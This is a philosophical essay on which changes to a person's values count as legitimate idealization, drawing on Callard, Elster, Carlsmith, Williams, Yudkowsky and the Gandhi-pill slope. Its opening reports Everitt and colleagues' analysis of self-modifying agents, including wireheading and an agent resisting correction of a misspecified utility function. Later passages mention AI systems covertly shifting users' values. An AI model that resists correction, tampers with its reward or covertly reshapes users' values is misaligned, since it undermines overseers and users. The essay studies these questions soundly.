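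The paper compares three kinds of agent.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best policy is to adopt a function that gives 1 to everything, which guarantees the maximum total.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would still be choosing. It therefore expects an edit to make no difference, and may damage itself by accident.
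- A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, and it predicts what its edited self would actually do.

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the command and then has no reason to play well. A realistic agent foresees that its edited self would win fewer games, so it doesn't use the command.

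The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is best by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a replacement policy would act worse than the original after some possible observation, adopting it would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every observation some probability. The agent therefore won't adopt it, and the same argument applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself. The newer theorem applies to all of the best policies, including those that make harmless changes such as running faster.

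Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological" because they measure it by the original utility function. Their theorem shows that an agent can follow the present-value rule consistently even when it can rewrite itself at every step, but not that the original function deserves to be preserved. They note that the agent will resist correction if its designers specified the function wrongly, and that an agent meant to learn its values may rewrite itself to stop learning.

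The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, that nobody else can modify it, and that its utility function depends only on what happens in the world, not on the modifications themselves. The theorem covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to.

### Where the rule fails for people

That last assumption fails for people like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who cares about what he wants as well as what happens to him. A utility function that ignores modifications cannot include his wish to be free of a craving. A theorist could drop the assumption and let *U*<sub>now</sub> include such wishes, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

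This is part of a larger problem, which is that people have no single *U*<sub>now</sub>. The present-value rule forbids curing the addict if his craving sets the scores, but permits it if his wish to refrain sets them. The woman who quarreled with her brother at the funeral would approve different edits that evening than she would a month later. Idealizing subjectivists can't look up the true *U*<sub>now</sub> first, because a person, unlike the paperclip machine, has no stored utility function to read.

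The rule also blocks growth toward values that a person doesn't yet hold. Suppose the pianist finds string quartets dull and now values an evening of them at 1 point. A music appreciation course would lead her to love them and spend 100 of her piano evenings listening to them. By her present values, each of those evenings would be worth 5 points less, and her total would fall from 7,600 to 7,100. The rule forbids the course for the same reason that it forbade the pebbles. Her later rating of 10 for each of those evenings doesn't count, because she would have said the same about the pebbles.

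A defender might reply that she already wants something more general, such as enjoyment, and that the course is a good way to get it. But the edited woman would enjoy her pebbles enormously, so a general desire for enjoyment would also justify that edit. A better reply is that she wants to enjoy *music*. That works for a pianist, but not for someone who has never cared about music.

### Callard on aspiration

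Yet people do set out to acquire values they lack, and it often seems reasonable. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person acquires skills, habits or desires that serve what they already value. The present-value rule allows self-cultivation, such as a pianist practicing scales.

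Callard's main example is a music class. In *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)*, an interview excerpt on the blog Leiter Reports (2018), she asks why anyone would take one. A student who needs the class presumably can't see the value of music yet, so she can't give the natural answer, that music is valuable. If she takes the class only to please a friend, her reason has little to do with music.

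Callard's solution is a kind of reason she calls proleptic. According to the abstract of her *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone with such a reason is aware that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it. The bookseller Schweitzer Online, describing Callard's book *Aspiration*, calls these reasons "acknowledged defective versions" of the ones that aspirants expect to grasp eventually. The student may well begin by wanting to impress her friend, but she treats that motive as a stand-in. A classmate who wants only a good grade would be satisfied once he got it, but she would think the class hadn't worked if she got the grade and still didn't appreciate the quartets.

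Aspiration also differs from a direct edit because the person does part of the work of changing. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration* contrasts Callard's account with the view that a person decides to be changed and the change then happens by itself. A pill that made someone love Beethoven overnight would work that way. The student in the class has to keep herself awake through the music and keep trying to hear what is in it.

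This is a good reply to the present-value rule, which treats a person's present values as a finished list of scores. The aspirant thinks that some of her own scores are too low because of a failing in herself. A more generous rule could permit a change that she is already working toward for that reason. It would allow the quartets and still forbid the pebbles, as long as she senses that she is missing something in the quartets but not in the pebbles. Williams could probably accept this too, because his motivational set includes a person's projects, and learning to love music is a project.

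But a sense of missing something can mislead. A cult recruit may also feel that she understands the leader's wisdom poorly, and may work just as hard to understand it better. Callard writes of *progress* in values, which is easiest to understand if some values are worth reaching whatever anyone wants. An idealizing subjectivist can't appeal to such values. People can also grow without aspiring to, like the nurse who went to Antarctica because of a staff shortage and came to love it.

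### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain what he called adaptive preferences, wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person intending it. The fox has neither learned anything about the grapes nor decided to stop wanting them. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberate character planning, as when someone trains herself to be content with a modest income.

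A woman who grew up in a village where no school would take girls may say that she never wanted to study. She now places no value on studying. If a school opened to girls and someone offered to awaken her curiosity, the present-value rule would forbid the change, because it would lead her to spend time on lessons, which is a waste by her present values. The rule would protect a preference she has only because no school would take her.

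Scoring the result by the edited values is no better. Trimming anyone's desires to fit their circumstances would then score well, however bad those circumstances were. A prisoner who came to want only to sit in his cell would get a perfect score. The pebble-counter scores so well for much the same reason, since what she wants never runs out.

Second-order desires may not help the woman either, since they can adapt too. She may be proud of having no interest in books and wish to stay that way. Aspiration depends on a sense that something is missing, and she may never have had the experiences that would produce one.

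Excluding every desire that a lack of options has shaped would exclude too much. A man of fifty who no longer wants to be a professional footballer has also adapted to what he can't have, and he seems better off for it. Elster's distinction helps only a little, because he may never have decided to give up the wish and may have just noticed one day that it was gone.

A more promising approach is to ask what would happen if the option became available. If the woman's indifference ends when the school opens, it depended on the school being closed, and a theorist has reason to discount it. If it persists, she may still know too little about studying to judge, and a term at the school would give her better grounds for an opinion. The term might also change her in other ways, through her classmates' company or the approval of a teacher she admired. The theorist would then have to work out how much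 of any new interest came from what she had learned about studying.

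## Telling learning from tampering

If a term at the new school left the village woman eager to study, asking her why might not show whether she had learned something. She would probably say she had, even if she mostly wanted to please her teacher. A theorist could instead ignore her opinion of the change and look only at how it came about. This test would allow changes that come from learning and reject those that come from tampering, whatever values resulted.

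### The novel and the machine

Carlsmith gives two cases that such a test should be able to handle. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live. She can't easily keep it out of her idealization, because a fully informed reasoner knows what every book contains.

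The other case is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to rank that time above everything else, because it sends strong reward signals to the brain. These signals are the same kind as those from travel, good food or falling in love. A man who cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change his ranking too. It might give him an addiction he was glad to have, or it might show him how good bliss really is.

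Both people can predict exactly what they would come to think, but that doesn't tell them whether to trust their future views. Their cases are hard partly because neither the novel nor the machine corrects a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preference change caused by learning or reasoning from "genuine" value change, which leaves a person's preferences no better informed than before. The new egoist would insist that she had learned something, so the theorist needs a way to check whether she had.

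A mild version of the novel may already exist. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with large language models temporarily shift people's value priorities, meaning the values active during a particular judgment, toward a more personal focus. The underlying hierarchy of values usually changes only over years. So a theorist should at least wait a while after any strong influence before asking the reasoner what it values. Waiting would let a temporary shift fade, but Carlsmith's readers become egoists and presumably stay that way.

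### Whether any message would have worked

One sign of tampering is that the influence would have worked whatever its content. Carlsmith imagines a fiery orator who can convince an audience of anything, and a pattern of pixels that does the same to anyone who looks at it. If the orator had favored cruelty instead of kindness, the audience would have left favoring cruelty.

This test makes sense for factual beliefs. An orator who can persuade people that two plus two is five is a poor source of arithmetic, because what he persuades them of doesn't depend on what is true. But according to idealizing subjectivists, there is no such truth about values for the orator to get wrong.

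The test also rejects attachments that few people would give up. Someone who loves their home town and family would probably have loved a different town if they had grown up there, or a different family if it had raised them. Most people know this and love their own town and family anyway.

The novel seems to pass because it converts people through what it says about how to live. A book of the same length about beekeeping would not make anyone an egoist. But suppose the author was skilled enough to write an equally effective novel in favor of altruism. If the theorist asks whether her skill would have worked with another message, the novel fails. The verdict on the machine similarly depends on what the theorist counts as its content. If the content is the bliss, it matters a great deal, since nobody would come to prefer an hour of boredom. But if the machine could attach the same reward signals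 to counting pebbles, its users would presumably come to rank that activity first, and then the content hardly matters.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a change is acceptable. Carlsmith worries that some ideas might, because of their content, take over anyone who encounters them. A theorist who suspects that the novel contains such an idea will not be reassured to learn that a book about beekeeping would have had no such effect.

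### Whether the change bypassed reasoning

Philosophers of autonomy ask a similar question about when a person's values are their own. Imagine two women with the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed her character in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, argues that only their histories can explain why the first woman has her values autonomously and the second does not. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of models that represent people only by their preferences. These models leave out the reasons that would justify some changes and not others, so they tend to treat every change as equally valid.

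John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes a historical test for whether a desire is autonomous, and Mele quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). The person must not have resisted the desire's development while attending to it, or must be someone who would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Not resisting is a weak form of approval, but the requirements about self-reflection concern the process that produced the desire.

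Alfred Mele later developed a test that depends less on approval. As Weimer reports it, a person is compelled to have a value if it arose in a way that bypassed their capacities to control their mental life and that leaves them practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise one's values rationally. Mele makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, such as a smoker who hires a surgeon to remove a craving. He makes another for people who have, or once had, attitudes that would support identifying with the new value, unless those attitudes came from the same kind of tampering.

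The test handles the brainwashers and Gage's iron bar well, but its verdict on the machine is less clear. The machine's users don't reason their way to the new ranking, but most of them already valued pleasure, which might bring them under Mele's exception for supporting attitudes. His exception for people who arrange their own bypassing is hard to apply to idealization, because a theorist who imagines the original reasoner entering the machine has not asked that person's permission, unlike the surgeon, whom the smoker hired.

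For the novel, the answer depends on what "bypassing" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) examines several definitions. In the literal sense, an influence bypasses reason only if it works without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The novel clearly doesn't do this, since its reader follows the story and thinks about it. A looser definition covers any influence that people don't notice. That could include the novel, because the altruist might not notice that the egoists in the book get all the good jokes.

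The loosest definition of tampering covers every non-rational influence. That includes the jokes, graphic pictures of smoking's effects, and Golden Rule appeals to imagine being on the receiving end. Brandt and Lewis could hardly accept this definition, because much of the vivid imagination they require would count as tampering. A theorist could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but would then have to say which ones, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

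Some harmful influences also work through a person's ability to reason. Moti Gorin describes a candidate who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will think he is like them, which works only because the voters can draw that inference. Massimo Renzo, whose 2025 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, defines manipulation as intentionally exploiting people's ability to act on reasons to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. To apply this definition to the novel, a theorist would need to know whether the reader had good reasons to remain an altruist, which is what the idealization was meant to determine.

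Renzo's definition also requires an intention, but Carlsmith's novelist may be sincere, and a machine intends nothing. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, raises this problem for social media. Standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, but nobody can identify one in many cases of algorithmic curation. There is some disagreement about whether influence without a manipulator is a problem. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2025) treats unnoticed changes in values as a problem that designers of AI systems should address, and reports a reply by Aboodi that such shifts are not a problem independently of manipulation. For idealization, at least, intention can't be essential, because a permission rule has to exclude the iron bar even though it had no intention.

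Weimer thinks a good history is not enough to make a value autonomous, because people can lose control of a value after acquiring it freely. In an example of Mele's, Alice, an addiction specialist, becomes addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later judges that she should stop, but she can't. Weimer adds Beth, who has the willpower to quit but is too absorbed in her next fix ever to consider it. He concludes that people have a value autonomously only if they remain inclined and able to review it when new evidence appears, and could drop it if the review went against it.

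This is a useful check on the machine. A man who spends a month outside it, thinks about what he has been missing and still ranks it first is in a much better position than one who can think only of getting back in, as Beth would. The check is less useful for the novel. Weimer imagines Martin Luther learning that a rebellious translator had forged the biblical passages behind his views, which would give him reason to review them. The new egoist's values don't rest on a factual claim that anyone could expose as false, so she may never meet evidence against them.

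Christman doubts that a test can entirely ignore people's wishes. For any process a theorist forbids, he says, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. The smoker who hires a surgeon is a mild example. But tampering can also change people's wishes. Christman points out that severe conditioning might make someone identify with an implanted desire even after learning where it came from. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so that they regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion.

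### Whether a sound deliberative route exists

Williams's account of reasons suggests a different test. He holds that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their present motivational set. A theorist could turn this into a rule that permits a new desire if sound deliberation could lead to it from the old ones. In *Internal and external reasons*, deliberation includes finding means to an end, but also working out how to satisfy two desires at different times, deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, and settling what would make for an entertaining evening.

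His example of someone with no such route is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family wants him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. A sufficiently moving speech might make him want to enlist and even believe that he had good reason to. But he wouldn't have come to want or believe this by deliberating from anything he cared about before.

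The novel could work in either way. Suppose the altruist recognizes herself in a character who helps people mostly to be thanked. She already despises vanity, so she could reason from her old values to giving up some of her good works, though perhaps not all the way to egoism. Or suppose the narrator is such good company that kindness starts to seem dull. Then she is more like Owen after the speech. Her becoming an egoist doesn't show which of these happened, since Williams denies that egoists are characteristically irrational.

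Many readers would be somewhere in between, and Williams doesn't think there is a line to find. He places rational thought, inspiration and conversion on a continuum with "no fixed boundaries". *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces this to his views that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation and that a person's motivations can be indeterminate. The altruist, for example, may never have been clear about how much she cared for strangers.

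Williams considers the vagueness a virtue of his theory. He thinks only his opponents need a sharp boundary, because they want to accuse people of irrationality. But idealizing subjectivists need a fairly sharp one too, because on their view the permitted changes determine what is valuable for a person. If it is indeterminate whether the novel counts as a permitted influence, it may be indeterminate whether helping strangers is valuable for this woman. A subjectivist can tolerate some borderline cases, but this one concerns most of what she has lived for.

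The machine does worse on this test. Its user might decide to try it after deliberating, but the strength of the reward then changes his ranking, whatever he thinks about pleasure. A defender could reply that feeling the bliss is the only way to find out what it is like, as with the experiences Paul calls transformative. That would make the machine partly a source of knowledge, but the user still wouldn't have reached the new ranking by reasoning. People who fall in love don't reach their new ranking by deliberating either, so a theorist who rejects the machine for this reason has to explain why love is acceptable.

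### McDowell on conversion

Williams used the idea of a deliberative route to argue against external reasons, which would apply to people whatever their motivations. If Owen had an external reason to enlist, he would have to be able to acquire the motivation by considering the matter correctly. Williams took this to mean deliberating correctly, and then argued that Owen has no motivation for the deliberation to start from. McDowell (1995), in *Might there be external reasons?*, objects that someone could come to see a matter correctly without deliberating correctly, through something more like a conversion.

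For example, a man who has always thought that charity was for fools spends a month nursing a dying neighbor. No argument that appealed to his old desires would have moved him, but he now sees other people's needs as reasons to help. McDowell can say that the reasons were there all along and that the month let the man see them. Wang Huaping (2024) defends a similar view in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), arguing that conversion is a psychological mechanism distinct from deliberation and that the beliefs about reasons it produces can by themselves motivate people.

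If this is right, a rule that requires a deliberative route is too strict, because it would keep the man as he was. But the woman who reads the novel may also feel that she has been blind for years and can suddenly see. McDowell and Wang can treat the two conversions differently because they think there are reasons that a converted person can be right or wrong about. Idealizing subjectivists don't believe in such reasons, so if they permit any conversions, they need another ground for allowing the nurse's but not the reader's.

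### Ammann on legitimate change

Nora Ammann's 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that human values are malleable and that only some ways of changing them are legitimate. AI systems should therefore avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe how a change in values comes about, regardless of whether the new values are good. She describes people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he hears what he was missing. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it too. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case is in between.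 A recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley jazz videos, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

The novel meets this criterion fairly well, since anyone can put a book down after three chapters. But unlike Daniel, who sensed that jazz had something to offer him, the altruist has no such sense about egoism, so her case may be closer to Finley's. The machine meets the criterion less well if each visit makes it harder to stay away.

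Antidepressants are an awkward case for Ammann's criterion of self-determination. A severely depressed man may be in no condition to direct how his values change, and the pills may change what he cares about without giving him a reason, yet few people would call his recovery illegitimate. He may well have chosen to take the pills, but the smoker's surgeon could say the same of his patient. Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point and accepts that it will sometimes rule out good changes. She would refuse to press a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the process preserved everyone's control over it.

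Ordinary life involves much less self-determination than Daniel's story suggests. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) surveys research on how preferences shift with age, bodily states, the mere passage of time and people's own actions. Few people direct these changes. A theorist who required strict self-determination would have to reject many of the changes that come with growing up.

Researchers who classify real conversations face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models, includes criteria for deciding whether an AI has distorted a user's values. One exemption covers users whose values adjust naturally after they correct a factual misunderstanding. This is a good test of process, but it can't assess the influence of a novel that corrects no facts. Another exemption covers users who reflect on the AI's perspective and feel that their new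 view authentically represents their values. This test again relies on approval, which the new egoist would presumably give.

### What each test decides

The tests give the same answers in the easiest cases but different ones in the cases in between. All of them permit the man with the bottle to smell it and learn that it holds petrol, and all rule out what the cult did to Elsa.

| Test | Egoist novel | Bliss machine | Love of a home town |
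|---|---|---|---|
| Would any content have worked? | Permits it, unless the author's skill could have sold any message | Open, because it is unclear what counts as content | Rejects it |
| Did it bypass reasoning? | Permits it on the literal meaning, open on looser ones | Rejects it for users who can't reconsider, open for others | Open, because a small child has little reasoning to bypass |
| Does a deliberative route lead there? | Depends on what moved the reader | Rejects it, unless feeling bliss counts as deliberating | Rejects it, because people rarely deliberate their way to it |
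| Did the person direct it? | Leans toward permitting it | Leans toward rejecting it | Leans toward rejecting it, because children don't choose where they live |

A theorist could combine the tests and permit only changes that pass all of them. This would rule out the cult and probably the machine. The original reasoner could still love their home town, since the rule covers only changes made during idealization. But if the reasoner spent fifty years thinking in another town, the rule would not allow them to grow fond of it.

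## Who sets the rule, and in what order the changes are made

A theorist who chooses tests for which changes count as tampering must also justify those tests. Another theorist could drop one, or make the same changes in a different order, and end up with a reasoner who wants different things. Idealizing subjectivists have no independent record of the person's values to settle the dispute.

### Enoch's challenge

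Enoch argues that people have a reason to repair a watch or a mind only if there is an independent truth for it to track. His challenge applies to every part of a permission rule. A subjectivist can't appeal to such a truth, and so needs another reason for each change, whether it gives the reasoner more facts, a calmer temper or a better memory. Sobel's reply addresses only changes that give the reasoner more facts.

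Sobel also sets out several other reasons that Enoch considered. One is that idealized theories give more believable answers than theories based on actual wants. Enoch replies that philosophers could construct many theories that fit the same answers, so a good fit isn't enough to recommend one of them. Another is Lewis's point that people already trust a desire more when they have imagined its object fully. Enoch thinks this habit counts against subjectivists, because people who imagine an option more fully usually believe they are finding out how good it is, which presupposes the independent truth that subjectivists deny.

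A subjectivist can reply that people are wrong to believe in an independent truth but that their habit is worth keeping anyway. Similarly, someone may think that a tomato is red only because of how it looks to people, and still check its color in daylight rather than under a yellow street lamp, because that is how people settle disagreements about color. Enoch concedes that this revisionary reply is stronger than the others. The concession is large because, as Sobel points out, many leading idealizers offered their theories in this spirit. But a theorist who relies on people's habits has no guidance in cases those habits don't cover, such as a brain the size of a galaxy.

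Most of the remaining replies support adding information and little else. Williams held that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. Sobel mentions a Humean argument that desires can't be true or false, but that reasoning can't further improve a desire someone forms with all the facts in view. Carlsmith is drawn to the thought that a fully informed person has no reason to put off a decision in case something new turns up, because they already have everything the world can provide. Enoch has since answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which starts from the observation that these philosophers rarely let all of people's actual responses determine what is valuable.

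The same question arises for theories without idealization. Donald Hubin bases his theory on the intrinsic desires people actually have, and Enoch asks why those desires should count and others should not.

If these replies succeed, they justify telling the reasoner the facts, but they don't settle whether to remove guilt, how much coherence to demand, or which new concepts to add. To settle those questions, a theorist could appeal to a standard that applies whatever anyone thinks of it, to the original reasoner's attitudes, or to the idealized reasoner's attitudes.

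### A standard independent of the reasoner

Full information is the most promising independent standard, but even that may conflict with what a person wants. Carlsmith describes someone who cares little about the truth and would, if he could, alter his own mind to end all inquiry and keep some comforting false beliefs. A theorist who insists on informing him overrides one of his clearest preferences.

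Information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these views, but he can't determine which one from facts about suits or children.

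Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, a process of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. But the method doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Giovanni will stop buying suits if he cares most about simple principles, but if he trusts his judgments about cases, he will conclude that there must be a difference he hasn't noticed.

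Carlsmith considers taking the weights from subjects that have right answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, perhaps Giovanni should favor simple principles in ethics. But simplicity is useful in physics because it helps physicists find the truth, and a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about value for Giovanni to find. A parliament of simulated selves has a similar problem, because someone must give it voting rules before it can vote on anything, including the rules themselves.

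Believers in objective value can avoid this difficulty, at least in principle, by saying that the right weights are whichever ones lead Giovanni to the truth.

### The original reasoner's attitudes

A subjectivist's natural alternative is to let the person's own views about method set the rule, as with the poet who trusts herself most when she is emotionally moved.

Most people have never thought about most of the changes a theorist might make, and are often undecided about the rest. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting method. Telling the group to vote on the question using the best method doesn't help.

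A person's choices may not reveal an implicit plan for working out their values that a theorist could simply carry out. For example, a man might design one kind of parliament for his simulated selves on a sunny morning and another after a bad breakfast. If the theorist asks which design represents him better, his answer may also depend on the weather or what he ate.

People who have a firm opinion about method can be wrong about it. Suppose a woman believes that she should drop any attachment she can't derive from a general principle, then learns that this would end her loyalty to a difficult old friend. She might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed, but a rule that makes her opinion about method final would end the loyalty anyway. The rule would also give that opinion power over everything else she cares about. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too, because her opinion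 about method is only one more of her attitudes.

Some people would choose a disastrous method of changing their own minds. One might happily look at a pattern of pixels that can convince a viewer of anything. His friends would want to say that he wouldn't choose this if he were better informed, but they would be appealing to an idealized version of him.

### The idealized reasoner's attitudes

Letting the idealized reasoner choose the rule for which changes are allowed is circular, because the theorist needs a rule to say who the idealized reasoner is. Defining the best voting method as the one that the best voting method would select has the same problem.

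One way to use the circle is to look for a self-ratifying procedure, meaning one that the resulting reasoner approves of. This condition is very easy to meet. Elsa, whom the jazz cult drugged and coerced, now approves of what the cult did. Carlsmith observes that anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. A theorist can make any procedure self-ratifying by adding a last step that makes the reasoner grateful for all the earlier ones.

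That extra step is often unnecessary, because a reasoner that has come to care only about paperclips will be glad about whatever led it to make them.

The condition can also exclude good procedures. A woman who studies honestly for ten years might end up unsure whether studying had improved her judgment. Her procedure would then fail the condition while Elsa's passes, even though her doubts make her more trustworthy than Elsa.

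A theorist could instead have other reasoners check each step. Carlsmith's ten copies might take a step only if ten more copies would endorse it after a thousand years of thought. But the steps in the second group's reasoning could be mistaken too. If the original line of thought has 100 steps and each check takes another 100, the first layer of checking has 10,000 steps and the next has a million.

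The theorist has to stop at some layer of review, and nobody checks that layer. A real committee can stop when another review is unlikely to be worth the effort. An idealizing subjectivist can't give that reason, because all the work is hypothetical. The procedure is also supposed to determine what is valuable for a person, and there always seems to be a slightly more careful procedure.

### Yudkowsky's staged procedure

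Yudkowsky agrees that a person can't ask what they would mean by "wiser" if they were wiser. But they can ask what they would mean by it if they knew more and thought faster, because those two changes don't depend on any definition of wisdom. This suggests a procedure with stages:

1. Give the original reasoner more knowledge and speed.
2. Ask the resulting reasoner what "wiser" means.
3. Make that reasoner wiser in the sense it has just given.
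4. Ask again, and repeat until the definition stops changing.

The process has to start with the person as they are now. Yudkowsky compares the extrapolation to climbing a mountain from the foothills of the current self, and says a person's volition can't "reach down like a skyhook" and lift it up.

For example, a woman may start out believing that a wise person never gets angry. She then learns a lot of history, including the lives of calm people who stood by while terrible things happened. Now she thinks that wisdom includes knowing when to be angry. Once she is wiser in this sense, she sees how often her anger has rested on guesses, and decides that wisdom also includes being ready to admit ignorance. In the next round she changes nothing, so the process stops.

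Her last definition is self-ratifying, like the cult's. But at every stage she became what she had just said she wanted to become, whereas Elsa never asked for the drugs. This makes the procedure much better than self-ratification alone.

Repeatedly revising the definition of wisdom may not produce a single answer. A bold person might define wisdom as caution, become cautious, and then define it as boldness, so the definition would never settle. Or two equally sensible starting rules might lead to different final definitions. Yudkowsky allows for several endpoints, each best by its own criterion. This doesn't trouble him much as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

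He can accept this because he is designing an AI, and his first rule only has to work well enough for people to use it to find a better one. Two endpoints that disagree are a more serious problem for a subjectivist who says that the endpoint determines what is good for this woman. The first stage is also not entirely neutral, because someone has to decide which facts she learns first and what counts as thinking faster, without the wisdom that the procedure is meant to produce.

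Yudkowsky also wants to track "distance", or how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the original reasoner. At a short distance, the reasoner would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Each round of the procedure is likely to add some distance.

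### When the order decides the result

Suppose a man has spent years pouring old paint thinner into the ground behind his workshop. He doesn't know that it reached a neighbor's well and damaged her kidneys. He also lies awake feeling guilty about trifles, such as forgotten birthdays, and wants this to stop. A theorist considers two changes: telling him about the well and deleting his capacity for guilt. The theorist will make the deletion only if the man approves of it just before it is made.

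If he learns about the well first, he feels dreadful and wants to sell the workshop to pay for her treatment. The theorist then offers to delete his guilt, but he refuses because he thinks he should feel guilty and suspects that without the guilt he would find an excuse not to pay.

If the theorist offers to remove his guilt before he learns about the well, he gladly accepts, because the only guilt he knows about concerns birthdays. When he then learns about the well, he is sorry that his neighbor is ill, just as he would be if something else had caused it, and he sends her a card. When the theorist offers to restore his guilt, he refuses, because it would make him miserable and wouldn't heal her kidneys.

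Both versions of the man know the same facts, and each approved of every change the theorist made to him. Looking back, each also approves of the order in which he went through the changes. The order matters because his permission depends on what he is like when the theorist asks for it. If the theorist had made both changes without asking, the man might have ended up the same whichever came first.

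There is a fairly good case for letting him learn first. When he accepted the deletion, he was thinking about birthdays and had no idea what else he was giving up. By Sobel's argument about desires formed in ignorance, he didn't really want *that* deletion. Learning first also leaves him free to choose the deletion later, while the deletion removes what would have made him refuse it. Both points support Yudkowsky's decision to begin with knowledge.

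Gaining knowledge can't always be the first change. A patient may be so frightened when the doctor says "tumor" that she can't take in the rest until someone calms her. The order in which the facts are presented also matters, as it did with the photographs and the film of motorcycling.

A theorist could try both orders and keep only the wants that appear in both results. That would keep the man's hope that the neighbor recovers, but it wouldn't tell him whether to sell the workshop, which is the decision he faces, because the two versions of him disagree about it. Yudkowsky would allow designers to try a second order of evaluation if the first gave no coherent answer about what humanity wants, but not to search through every possible order. If neither worked, he would accept that humanity doesn't want anything coherent.

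### The Gandhi pill

Like the series of ever cleverer Joes, a series of approved changes can end somewhere the original reasoner would reject. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander returns to the pill that would turn Gandhi into a murderer, which Gandhi would refuse even for $1 million. Alexander then offers him the same money for a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi would still not hurt anyone after taking it, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

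Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 points less reluctant than he is now, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95. But the Gandhi at 95 will decide whether to take the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with going down to 90.

| Reluctance of the Gandhi who decides | Lowest level he accepts | Total money at that level |
|---|---|---|
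| 100 | 95 | $5 million |
| 95 | 90 | $10 million |
| 90 | 85 | $15 million |
| … | … | … |
| 5 | 0 | $100 million |

After a hundred pills, Gandhi has no reluctance left. Each version of him approved of the pills he took, but the original would have been horrified by their combined effect. The present-value rule can't prevent this if each version considers only his own few pills and judges them by his own values.

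A Gandhi who foresaw the whole series would refuse the first pill, as Everitt's realistic agent would. Alexander also finds this odd, because it means giving up a million dollars to avoid a change that people might never notice.

He calls his solution a Schelling fence. A Schelling point is an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line, and it becomes a fence when someone credibly commits to staying behind it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth. He needs a commitment this strong because the Gandhi at 95 will want to move the fence to 90.

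The same thing happens without pills. Alexander describes playing a computer game the night before work. He means to stop at midnight, which makes a good fence because it is a round number. But at midnight ten more minutes seem harmless, and at 12:10 another ten do too.

### Stopping points and checks against the original

An idealizing theorist doesn't need oaths or friends to end the process and can stipulate that it stops after a hundred years or three rounds, but justifying the number is harder. A man trying to get to bed can choose any memorable time, because he only needs one he will stick to. But if the last round determines what is good for a person, choosing three rounds instead of four could decide whether she should have children.

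Gandhi's limit of 95 is less arbitrary than midnight, because it marks the point where the original Gandhi stops being comfortable. A theorist can therefore ask the original reasoner, rather than the latest version, about every change. The original Gandhi would approve five pills and reject the sixth, so no one would need to pick a number in advance.

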